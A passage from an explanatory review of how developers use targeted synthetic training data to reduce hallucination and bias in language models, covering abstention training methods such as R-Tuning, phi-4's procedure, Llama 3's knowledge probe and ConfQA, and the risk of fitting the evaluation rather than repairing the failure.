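# Synthetic data for correcting hallucination and bias in AI models, and the risk of fitting the evaluation

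## What targeted synthetic data is and which failures it is used for

Synthetic data are data produced by a model or an algorithm rather than written by people or recorded by websites and instruments. Targeted synthetic data are training examples that developers generate or alter to correct one identified failure of a model. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. For example, if a model invents birthdays for people it has no record of, its developers can have another program write several thousand questions about obscure people, pair each question with a reply admitting that the model doesn't know, and train the model further on the pairs. The program that writes the examples, usually a language model itself, is called the generator.

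Much synthetic text is used to stretch the supply of ordinary text rather than to correct particular failures. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mentions two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of rephrased text in a single corpus, Nemotron-CC. Commercial developers disclose that they use synthetic data but seldom say what for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the kinds of generator and adds that some were in-house models not on the market. It doesn't give the data's purpose, so outsiders cannot tell how much was used to correct particular failures.

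*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) dates attempts to simulate scarce data to at least the 1970s. Engineers with too few examples of a rare case, such as a fraudulent payment, long relied on oversampling, which repeats the rare examples or blends them into new ones. In the 2010s neural networks learned to generate realistic data, and developers, particularly in face recognition, used simulated images to fill in groups that their photographs covered badly. For language models, the shift to synthetic data came with instruction data, the questions and tasks that turn a text predictor into an assistant. People wrote these at first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collection, Natural Instructions, with 61 tasks and 193,000 examples, and then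 Self-Instruct, which replaced most of the human writers. Self-Instruct starts from a small set of human-written instructions and repeatedly prompts a language model for new tasks, inputs and answers. *Programming with Data* (2026) traces the later development through WizardLM, which rewrites instructions to make them harder, and Orca, which trains on a stronger model's explanations, to the Phi models and their synthetic textbooks.

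### The failures

A hallucination is a confident statement that is false or that the supplied source does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model also hallucinates if it summarises a contract and adds a deadline the contract does not contain, even if the parties later agree on that deadline.

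Abstention is declining to give an answer because it is unknown or cannot be determined. The model asked for Kalai's birthday would have abstained if it had written "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, also counts replies that express high uncertainty or point out a fault in the question, but not replies that answer the question as written without a caveat. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly to include refusals of dangerous requests, which are more a matter of safety policy than of knowledge. It also distinguishes whether a question has an answer at all from whether the model is confident in its own answer. For example, nobody can say what Cleopatra dreamed on the night before she died, whereas Kalai's birthday is known to many people even though the model did not know it. Over-abstention is the error of declining to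 answer a question the model could have answered, such as what the capital of France is.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a model marks a hundred answers as 80 percent certain, about eighty should be correct, and if only fifty are, the model is overconfident. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence, which concerns one particular answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all possible answers. They also argue for using the term calibration much more broadly, so that hallucination, needless refusal and stereotyped writing all count as miscalibration, because in each case one can compare the outputs a model produces with the outputs it should produce. They offer this as a diagnosis and do not claim a common cause. The comparison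 is useful partly because it shows that the right outputs are harder to establish for some failures than for others. One can check Kalai's birthday in a register, but there is no such reference for the range of speech a model should give to the Black characters in its stories.

That second kind of problem is social bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays people based on their group rather than anything relevant to the request. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks for college advice in messages that imply the user is Black. Models disproportionately suggest historically Black colleges and leave out many of the others that a human adviser would consider.

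Under-representation is a property of the data, not of the model's behaviour. It occurs when a group or situation makes up too small a share of the examples for a model to learn it well. Rare diseases, for example, are scarce in clinical text by definition, as Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) point out in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*. Under-representation can cause bias, but so can plentiful text, for example if a corpus mentions nurses millions of times and nearly always calls them "she".

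### Where synthetic examples enter training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining the model works through general text, often trillions of tokens of it, and learns to predict each token from the ones before. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower a quantity called the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss falls whenever the model gives the text a higher probability, whether or not the text is true. Synthetic text in pretraining is mostly bulk data, such as paraphrased web pages and machine-written textbooks. A 2024 survey by Wen and colleagues found no research on teaching abstention during pretraining.

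Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example inputs paired with the desired responses. The loss is the same, except that it can count only the tokens of the response, as in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). The model learns to imitate whatever responses the examples contain. This makes SFT the simplest place to use targeted synthetic data. If developers replace a date with "I don't know", the same procedure that made the date more likely now makes that answer more likely. A generator may write the question, the response or both.

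Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as better. In the older form, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response will be preferred, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. A generator can write either response, and a model can also judge the pair in place of a human. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) names Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback as examples of preference data that strong language models helped to make. Pairs let a developer mark a response as wrong, which SFT examples cannot do. For example, if the prompt asks for an obscure chemist's birthday, the developer can mark "I don't know"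 as better than a date. If it asks for Mozart's, the developer can mark the date as better.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score well relative to the others in the group. Developers synthesise the questions and the scoring at this stage. The same survey describes SwS, which finds problems that a model keeps failing and generates new ones aimed at the same weaknesses. The score can come from a checker that runs code or compares the answer with a known one, or from an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. Kapania and colleagues also count these grades as synthetic data because they replace labels that human evaluators used to give.

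Post-training is all training after pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes synthetic data's success in post-training to how easily large amounts can be produced for specific, often narrow objectives, where human annotation is slow or expensive. Dividing training into these stages is a convention, though. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained in a single stage on almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, without supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In such a design, examples meant to correct a particular failure would have to go into the same mixture as the rest of the training data.

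### How a gap in the data becomes a failure

Instruction data nearly always pair a question with an answer. People who write such data look up what they do not know and leave out questions they cannot settle. *Know the Unknown* (2024) observes that most methods for synthesising instructions also explore questions with definitive answers. A model trained on such data is therefore given almost no examples of admitting ignorance.

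A training pair might give an obscure chemist's birthday as 9 May. The annotator found the date in an archive, but the model gets only the question and the date. If the date also appeared in the pretraining text, SFT brings out something the model already learned. If it did not, the loss still falls as the model puts more probability on "9 May", but what carries over to other chemists is the habit of answering a birthday question with a date. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) likewise names the mismatch between what a model learned in pretraining and what the fine-tuning examples require as a key cause of hallucination. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), when the model later gets a question it cannot answer, the most probable continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking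 answer.

Pretraining has already prepared the ground, and Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage. Call the set of valid statements V and the set of plausible errors E. Any pretrained model can double as a classifier, one that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They show that

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in classification) − |V|/|E| − δ

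where δ measures a form of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a classifier has nothing to go on for people whose dates it has never read. One consequence is that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always writes "I don't know" escapes the bound, because its δ is large. It is useless as a model of language, but it shows that the errors are avoidable. No amount of training will supply every birthday, whereas a model might learn to recognise which ones it lacks. The obvious hazard, as Hu and colleagues note, is that a model taught to write "I don't know" may withhold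 things it does know.

Models can also fail because their training data lack certain cases. Suppose a model is trained to sort emergency calls using ten thousand descriptions of chest pain, nearly all of them by men. Training fits the parameters mostly to men's descriptions, because mistakes on the few descriptions by women add little to the total loss. The natural remedy is to add more descriptions by women, since the data lack cases rather than a type of response. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls synthetic text invaluable for such imbalances, especially in fields like healthcare where real records are sensitive.

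### Ground truth, label and evaluation target

Ground truth means the facts of the matter. A label is the response that a training example gives as correct. The evaluation target is the test, score or rubric developers use to decide whether they have corrected the failure. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use the term "ground-truth label", which is fine when the question asks for the capital of France and the label is "Paris", but somewhat misleading when the label is "I don't know". Whether that response is right depends on whether the model knows the answer, so the same label can be correct for a small model and wrong for a larger one.

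Labels are less closely tied to the truth in generated examples, because the label is often chosen before the example is written. Apartsin and Aperstein describe pipelines in which developers specify the severity of a case in the prompt and the generator writes a patient's message to match. They call the result "embedded ground truth", but strictly it is a label. The generator may not have written an urgent case when the developers requested one, and there is no real patient to examine.

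| | Obscure birthday | Synthetic patient message | College advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The date, and whether this model knows it | How urgent the symptoms in the message are | Which colleges would suit this applicant |
| Label | "I don't know" | "Urgent", fixed before the generator wrote the message | A reply rewritten to name a wider range of colleges |
| Possible evaluation target | Share of test questions on which the model admits ignorance | Agreement with the labels of other synthetic messages | Difference between the lists that Black and white applicants receive |

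In every column, a model could do perfectly on the bottom row and still fail on the top row. For example, the college adviser could give everyone the same bad list.

### Goodhart's law, and what counts as a repair

Developers cannot check the ground truth in every conversation a model will have, so they use an evaluation target to guide their work. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, waiting times are a useful measure of a hospital, but once its managers' jobs depend on them, patients may be kept in ambulances outside, where their wait is not yet counted.

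Some tests of language models are poor measures from the outset, such as those that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know". Goodhart's law concerns measures that were good before they became targets. Suppose developers train a model on their birthday examples, then test it on a thousand new obscure names, and it answers "I don't know" for 990 of them. The model may have begun to detect which facts it can recall, in which case it will also answer "I don't know" when asked for the founding year of a village library, and will still give Mozart's birthday. But the result is equally consistent with a model that has only learned to answer "I don't know" when the word "birthday" appears next to an unfamiliar name, and that still invents founding years just as it did before.

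Developers have repaired a model if it no longer fails where it otherwise would have, including in situations absent from both the training examples and the test, and if it still does well what it did well before. They have fitted it to the test if its score rose because of something the training examples share with the test, such as a topic, phrasing or format. This can happen unintentionally, for example when the same people write the examples and the test with the same idea of the failure in mind.

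Many results fall between the two. A model that responds "I don't know" instead of making up dates of any kind, but still makes up book titles, has improved, and that may be enough for a company that runs a genealogy service. But it would be a mistake to report the model's score on dates as a finding about hallucination in general.

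## Finding the gap and deciding what the right answer is

Developers need to know which inputs trigger a failure and what the model should have answered before they can write training examples to correct it. To find those inputs, they collect failures, sort them by type, guess at a cause and test the guess by changing the training data.

### Collecting and sorting failures

Users report failures only after a model is released. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, a program that searches for them beforehand. A developer writes a rubric describing a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF draws up to five prompt attributes from a long list, such as being in Russian or about cars, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. The model under test replies, and an LLM judge scores the reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the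 rubric. Attributes of prompts whose replies score high get more weight in the next round of about 360 prompts, and the scores usually level off within 15 rounds.

In one failure SURF found, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13 and replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Most of the failures recurred when the researchers reworded the prompts in twenty ways and sampled a hundred replies to each. Failure rates generally stayed in the tens of percent. But SURF finds only failures that someone thought to include in a rubric, and because it searches for failures, its results don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

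The next step is to sort the failures. *ErrorMap*, the method in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), uses a language model to summarise the first major error in each wrong answer and then arrange the summaries into layers of categories, so the categories depend on how that model describes errors. *FailureScope* (2026) instead groups tasks mostly by whether the same models fail them. To check that the groups were real, it shuffled each model's passes and failures among the tasks 1,000 times, which kept every model's pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. Pass rates alone could not explain the original groups.

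Sorting a model's errors can show that a failure is narrower than it looks. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple text filters caught 51.7 percent of the errors that a small model, Qwen-7B, made when writing MLIR, a language used inside compilers. One filter, which looked for three operators that don't exist, matched 35 percent of the errors. A fairly small set of examples might correct a fault like that.

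### Testing a suspected cause

Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released all its training data. It sometimes writes code when a prompt merely uses formal language. Murray and colleagues searched the training data for responses that resembled the faulty ones and counted the features their prompts shared. Formal and elaborate vocabulary came up 831 times among the 1,000 closest matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Only the developer of a closed model has the data to do this, and Anthropic has reported a gap it found in its own data.

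This is still a correlation, but for another failure, Murray and colleagues changed the data and retrained the model. Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented a thing he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response points out the mistake. The model learned to do this, but it also learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained versions on different numbers of questions about false inventions and different numbers of correctly answered questions about true ones. Removing false inventions or adding true ones reduced the wrongful denials. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of false inventions, so the fix did little harm to the intended behavior. They did not put these versions through the full reinforcement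 learning stage, which could change the size of the effect.

The 250 examples were themselves targeted data, meant to stop a model from accepting false premises, but the model partly learned the form of the question.

Researchers have used the same approach to test whether fine-tuning on facts a model lacks causes hallucination. If it does, the training should damage the model's answers about things it knew before. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares models trained on equal parts known and unknown facts with models trained only on known facts, using test questions about other facts the model had known well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) replaces known facts with unknown ones, which keeps the amount of training the same, and reports that performance drops as the unknown share grows.

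### A failure-guided system

In failure-guided generation, a program uses a model's recorded failures to decide which examples to write next. Yuan and Qian (2026) built such a system, Forge, in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*. Forge mainly improves a model's instructions without changing its parameters, though they also used its examples for training.

Each round of Forge starts with a small batch of training tasks. When the model gets less than full marks, a second language model uses the failed attempts to revise the instructions. It also files each attempt under a failure mode, which describes what went wrong without the names and details of the task. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results.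 Later it had to accept all the Venmo requests from roommates and coworkers, but it accepted only two of ten because it again read only the first page. The second model filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search". Yuan and Qian include the filing step because a generator given only a single failed task tends to reword it and change little else.

After 15 rounds without improvement on a separate set of validation tasks, Forge generates 10 or 25 new tasks, depending on the benchmark. It divides them among the failure modes in proportion to the number of failures recorded under each. The generator gets the description of the mode and one of the actual failures, and Forge rotates through four kinds of case. Yuan and Qian illustrate them with a failure on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. The question asked which actor played Marty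 McFly and co-hosted a particular Emmy ceremony. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". From this failure, Forge generated:

- a positive case, where the same correction applies: the full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* (Willard Carroll Smith II);
- a negative case, which looks similar but where the correction would be a mistake: the professional name of an Oscars host born Caryn Elaine Johnson (Whoopi Goldberg);
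- a boundary case, which changes one condition: the same Emmy clues, but now the question asks for the actor's professional name (Michael J. Fox);
- a stress case, which adds distractions: the full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday", among articles about other people called Prince (Prince Rogers Nelson).

If every case is positive, a model could get them all right by always giving the longest name it can find. Tülu 3's 250 false inventions had the same weakness, since the right response to every one was a denial. In a set of examples about obscure birthdays, Mozart's well-known birthday is a negative case.

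A separate verifier, which can use the same search tools as the generator, then checks whether each task is valid, has the correct answer, and fits the failure mode and the kind of case requested. On the four benchmarks that Yuan and Qian audited, 234 of 270 attempts passed. The verifier rejected 25 on quality, including 18 it judged invalid, usually because the answer was wrong or the evidence was incomplete. GPT-5.5 served as both generator and verifier, so it may miss its own errors.

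On eight benchmarks, revising the instructions raised the average score from 55.66 to 64.17. Adding tasks generated from randomly chosen examples lowered it to 62.38. Guiding generation with failure modes raised it to 68.24, and also using the four kinds of case raised it to 72.18. Most of the benchmarks have only about 100 questions, so the small drop may be noise, but the ten-point gap between random and fully guided generation is less likely to be.

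Yuan and Qian also trained a model's parameters with GRPO on three of the benchmarks, with and without Forge's examples. The examples raised the scores from 57 to 65, from 69 to 73 and from 43 to 51 in the same number of training steps. But the models trained without Forge's examples got no other synthetic examples in their place. On HotPotQA they had 100 training tasks instead of 180, so the gain might come from the extra tasks rather than from aiming them at failures.

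### Does it matter where the examples are aimed?

Comparisons between training sets can easily mislead when one set is larger. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) found that adding more responses to the original questions worked better than adding synthetic questions when both training sets had the same number of examples. Before the totals were matched, adding synthetic questions had seemed better than training on the original ones.

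A targeted set differs from a random set of the same size in two ways. It targets particular kinds of example, and it is more concentrated, because a few kinds make up most of the set. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (Dobhal and Singh, 2026) separated these two differences in a task far from language, drawing the exact outline of an animal that blends into its background.

Dobhal and Singh sorted 4,040 unlabelled real photographs into 75 clusters and measured how uncertain the model was about each cluster. They then added 1,000 synthetic images to a shared pool of 4,447, with more images resembling the clusters where uncertainty was high. In one control, they shuffled the uncertainty scores among the clusters, so the shares stayed the same sizes but were assigned at random. In another, they reversed the ranking, so the largest shares went to the clusters the model was most certain about.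 They also tried allocating images by the model's true errors on the test set, which no real method could know in advance.

The models scored around 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Targeting beat random allocation by 0.0024 over eight training runs each. Dobhal and Singh had decided beforehand to count a difference only if it exceeded twice the run-to-run standard deviation, in this case 0.0069, and all the runs agreed on its direction. Using the true errors beat random allocation by 0.0008 over three runs. The reversed allocation had the highest average of the equally concentrated sets for both model designs and on both test sets, although those differences were also within the noise.

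A classifier could still tell the targeted set from a random one, but it could also do so after shuffling had made the scores meaningless. In an analysis that Dobhal and Singh ran after the main one, concentrated data improved one of the two model designs on measures of boundary accuracy, but the improvement was almost the same when the data was targeted the wrong way. The other design showed no clear effect.

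The experiment could detect a large effect, such as the difference of 0.0197 from a weaker training method, but it could have missed a small benefit from targeting. Targeting also had little chance of helping here because the clusters were poorly separated, and differences between them accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in error. In addition, the generator painted new backgrounds around existing animals, so it could not supply new animals where they were needed. For these reasons, Dobhal and Singh don't claim that uncertainty is useless as a guide.

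The evidence for targeting synthetic data is more favourable for language models. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) repeatedly picked the 1,000 examples on which a small model was least certain of its answers. In most of their experiments, GPT-4o then wrote new questions resembling those examples. On four mathematics and logic datasets, random selection needed 33 to 100 percent more data to match the best selection method.

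The selection method also mattered. Picking questions the model had got wrong worked well on three of the datasets but did much worse than random on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Picking answers that a reward model scored poorly did worse than random on an arithmetic puzzle, apparently because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. The selections that did worse than random also favoured some examples over others, which suggests that concentration alone doesn't explain the gains. But Kessler and colleagues did not run a shuffled control, so this is only indirect evidence.

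In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) targeted under-represented regions instead. They mapped a model's training examples by similarity and found that its accuracy in a region correlated at 0.81 with the number of examples there. Generating data in sparse regions beat random selection in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Granite 3.1 on the MATH benchmark with 1,000 examples, where the targeted data scored 0.321 and the random data 0.357. However, the targeted method builds each new problem from two existing ones and a blend of them, while the random version uses one, so the two methods differ in more than location. To show that the gain came from identifying the sparse regions, developers would need to compare against a set of the same size, equally concentrated and generated in the same way, but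 aimed at other regions.

### Four sources of a right answer

Diagnosis already assumes a right answer, since otherwise nothing would count as a failure. That answer can come from four places.

| Source | Example | Who can check it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| External fact | Franklin invented the lightning rod | Anyone with a reliable reference, or a program in the case of arithmetic | The reference is mistaken or out of date, or the generator made the answer up |
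| The model's own state of knowledge | "I don't know" for an obscure birthday | Only someone who can run that model and compare its answers with the true one | The model knows the fact but misses it in one wording, or guesses correctly; further training changes what it knows |
| A supplied document | The deadline in a contract | Anyone who has the document | The passage doesn't settle the question, or the label relies on outside knowledge |
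| A rule chosen by the designers | When a model should stop and respond to a user's distress | Only the designers can settle the rule, though others can check whether the labels follow it | The rule is vague or badly chosen, or people and LLM judges apply it inconsistently |

External facts are the easiest to check, but developers often don't check them. Kessler and colleagues assume that GPT-4o correctly answers the synthetic mathematics questions it writes. GPT-4o scores about 95 percent on GSM8K, so if its questions are equally hard, around one label in twenty is wrong. Kessler and colleagues were more careful with the arithmetic puzzle, where their generator could solve only 22.6 percent of the test items. They started from puzzles with known solutions, replaced some of the numbers with unknowns and worked backwards, then checked the results with a program.

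Researchers can't look up which real facts a model knows, so they have to infer this from its answers. If they invent facts, they can be sure that pretraining didn't include them. Checking a label against a document is easier, but a label that matches the document can still be false if the document is wrong, for instance if a contract gives the wrong address.

When the right answer depends on a rule, there may be no fact that settles it. In one of Murray and colleagues' examples, a user gives Gemini 3 some code with highly personal comments, and Gemini analyses the code and calls the comments "distracting and unsettling". Murray and colleagues count this as a failure because the response ignores the user's possible distress. Other designers might want a code reviewer to stick to the code. The labels will reflect whichever expectation the designers hold.

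Many labels depend on more than one source. Whether "I don't know" is the right answer depends on what the model can recall and on how confident it must be before it answers. If it is 60 percent confident of a birthday, somebody has to decide whether it should give the date. In the HotPotQA example, the facts determine which actor it was, but "Michael J. Fox" is wrong only because it doesn't match the benchmark's answer key. Forge treats the key as the truth, so it recorded a failure and generated examples to correct it, although most people asking who played Marty McFly would probably have been happy with the original answer.

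## Writing examples for questions beyond the model's knowledge

The label "I don't know" can be right for one model and wrong for another, so developers first ask the model the questions and grade its answers. They need these results to decide which questions to pair with an answer and which to pair with "I don't know."

### Early methods and what followed

Later methods follow R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly. According to *ConfQA*, a 2025 study from Meta, R-Tuning marks each training answer "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. After training, a program discards the answers that the model marks as unsure. Comparisons since then often use a simpler version that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

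The ConfQA researchers suspect that the original version is flawed because it gives the model correct answers to questions it got wrong. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) had warned of this danger in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* According to Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, a model generally learns the skill a task requires before it learns the new facts in the examples. Until it learns those facts, it can lower the loss by guessing, as with the obscure chemist's birthday.

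In a control experiment in *ConfQA*, researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on correct answers to simple factual questions, whether or not the model already knew them. The model then declined fewer questions on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, but answered nearly all of the additional ones wrong. Its share of wrong answers rose from 35.2 to 68.4 percent, while its share of right answers rose only from 16.8 to 17.8 percent.

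One approach is to teach the facts separately. Liu and colleagues first train a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA, on statements of the facts that the examples will need. They freeze this knowledge add-on and train a second, skill add-on to answer questions or write biographies. The facts are already available during this training, so inventing them does not lower the loss. They remove the knowledge add-on before the model is used, and the skill add-on then has to work with what the model learned in pretraining.

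The facts can be about people who don't exist. One knowledge add-on might contain only the birth year of a fictitious Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The skill add-on then has to write a different biography depending on which knowledge add-on is present. Developers can also use made-up facts to teach abstention. They restate some facts many times and others rarely or never, then label questions about the rare or missing ones "I don't know". Liu and colleagues report more factual output than existing methods achieved on short questions, biographies and medical answers.

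### The phi-4 procedure

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method, used to train Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model phi-4. The developers tested which questions the model could answer and changed the training responses to match. Without this training, phi-4 almost never declined to answer for lack of knowledge. If someone asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible name. The report includes the prompts the developers used.

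Phi-4's developers started with trivia questions from collections such as TriviaQA, which come with answer keys, and ran phi-4 on each question several times to estimate its chance of answering correctly. GPT-4o marks the answers, with instructions to compare each one with the key and not to solve the question itself. It can also return "uncertain".

GPT-4o then wrote four things for each question: a correct answer, a refusal, a bogus variant of the question that nobody could answer, and a refusal of the bogus variant. For the refusals, its instructions were to imagine being a language model that does not know the answer. A refusal may include related information that such a model does know. A bogus variant might replace Amelia Earhart with "Edgar Greenwood" in a question about crossing the Atlantic. The variants had to sound like real questions, and GPT-4o rated the quality of each one from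 1 to 5. Unlike the other refusals, refusals of bogus variants require no measurement of phi-4, but the one in this example is correct only if no Edgar Greenwood made the crossing.

Abdin and colleagues combined these pieces as follows:

| Question | SFT response | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 always right | Correct answer | Correct answer better than refusal |
| Usually right, sometimes wrong | Correct answer | Correct answer better than refusal; refusal better than wrong answer |
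| Usually wrong, sometimes right | Refusal | Correct answer better than refusal; refusal better than wrong answer |
| Always wrong | Refusal | Refusal better than wrong answer |
| Bogus | Refusal | None specified |

Suppose phi-4 answers a question correctly in four attempts out of ten. Because it is usually wrong, the SFT example is a refusal, and the four correct answers are not used. The DPO pairs do use them, ranking the correct answer above the refusal and the refusal above the wrong answer. That ranking is right however often the model succeeds. But phi-4 can't identify which of its possible answers is correct, so how often it answers depends on the relative strength of the two pairs' effects in training.

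The DPO pairs contain only the first five tokens of each response, probably because a refusal and an answer usually differ from the start. Elsewhere in the report, Abdin and colleagues argue that the useful signal in a pair comes from the tokens where two texts begin to diverge.

These examples made up a small part of the training. In the second of two rounds of DPO, pairs about unknown questions and pairs about safety together made up 43,842 of about 842,000, or 5 percent. During post-training, phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions, which it very rarely gets right. Its official score on the benchmark fell because the formula gives little credit for declining, but Abdin and colleagues consider the new behaviour better. The comparison is between stages of training, so some of the change could come from other data added at the same stages.

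Even after this fix, phi-4 sometimes makes up a biography when asked "Who is X?" with a plausible but unknown name. This may be partly because the seeds and the bogus variants were all trivia questions, which usually ask for one short fact.

### Llama 3's knowledge probe

Meta built similar data for Llama 3 but drew the questions from the model's own pretraining text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and cites Gekhman and colleagues for it. The knowledge probe has six steps:

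1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have it also judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have it write a refusal to use as the training response.

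The fifth step presumably separates invented answers from vague or evasive ones, which are wrong but less harmful. The word "consistently" in the last step makes the rule more lenient than phi-4's. If the model occasionally answers a question correctly, the probe does not turn that question into a refusal example.

Because every question comes from text in the pretraining data, a failure means the model did not retain the fact or cannot retrieve it. Developers can generate as many questions as they like without an answer key. But if a passage is wrong, the probe counts a repeated falsehood as knowledge. Meta therefore also collected a limited set of labelled data for sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. The description of the probe does not include a measure of how much it reduced hallucination.

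### ConfQA and its prompt

*ConfQA* does give measurements. The researchers took questions about single attributes of an entity, such as a person's birthplace, from DBPedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They covered well-known and obscure entities in equal parts. Llama-3.1-70B answered each question, and the larger Llama-3.1-405B compared the answer with the database. The training response was the correct answer if Llama-3.1-70B had been right, and "I am unsure about the answer" if it had not. They trained on only about 3,000 examples, in a single pass, and added the sentence "answer only if you are confident" to the prompts.

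The paper reports that hallucination fell from 20–40 percent to under 5 percent across several benchmarks. Its own results for DBPedia are slightly higher, at 5.2 percent. These are shares of all the questions, so a model that always declined would score zero. The number of correct answers lost therefore matters just as much:

| Test, with the prompt before and after training | Right answers | Wrong answers |
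|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 47.0% → 31.5% | 26.2% → 5.2% |
| IMDb (films) | 40.7% → 32.5% | 23.2% → 4.2% |
| SimpleQA | 16.8% → 4.9% | 35.2% → 2.1% |
| CRAG (simple and complex questions) | 57.5% → 39.4% | 20.2% → 4.4% |

On SimpleQA, training reduced the model's wrong answers by 33 points and its right answers by 12. On CRAG, it reduced wrong answers by 16 points and right answers by 18. The model was still selective on CRAG, because declining as many extra questions at random would have removed only 9 points of wrong answers and about 25 points of right ones. But if a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a right answer adds, the untrained model did better on CRAG.

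The prompt greatly reduced wrong answers, but only after training. On SimpleQA, the original model answered 35.9 percent of questions wrongly without the prompt and 35.2 percent with it. After training, it answered 26.8 percent wrongly without the prompt and 2.1 percent with it. The training seems to have tied most of the new behaviour to the prompt, since a version trained without the prompt answered only 6.7 percent wrongly, which shows that the examples could change the model's behaviour more broadly.

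The researchers recommend using the prompt to eliminate hallucinations and omitting it to keep as many right answers as possible. But a developer who tests only with the prompt will measure far less hallucination than users encounter without it.

The choice of training questions also had a large effect. When the researchers built the examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mixes facts with reasoning, correct answers on CRAG fell to 7 percent. They suspect that mixing the two lowered the model's general confidence. Training on the DBPedia examples barely changed the model's MMLU score, which went from 82.7 to 82.8.

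In the system Meta had in mind, a response of "I am unsure" triggers a web search. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 77.2 percent, compared with 78.1 percent when it always searched. Losing some correct answers because the model declines does little harm in this system, but it would do more in an assistant that works offline.

### Questions the model sometimes gets right

All of these methods turn a chance of success into a choice between two responses, and a handful of attempts is a poor guide to the chance. Take a question the model gets right 40 percent of the time. Suppose developers sample five answers and label the question "known" if at least three are correct. The probability of that is

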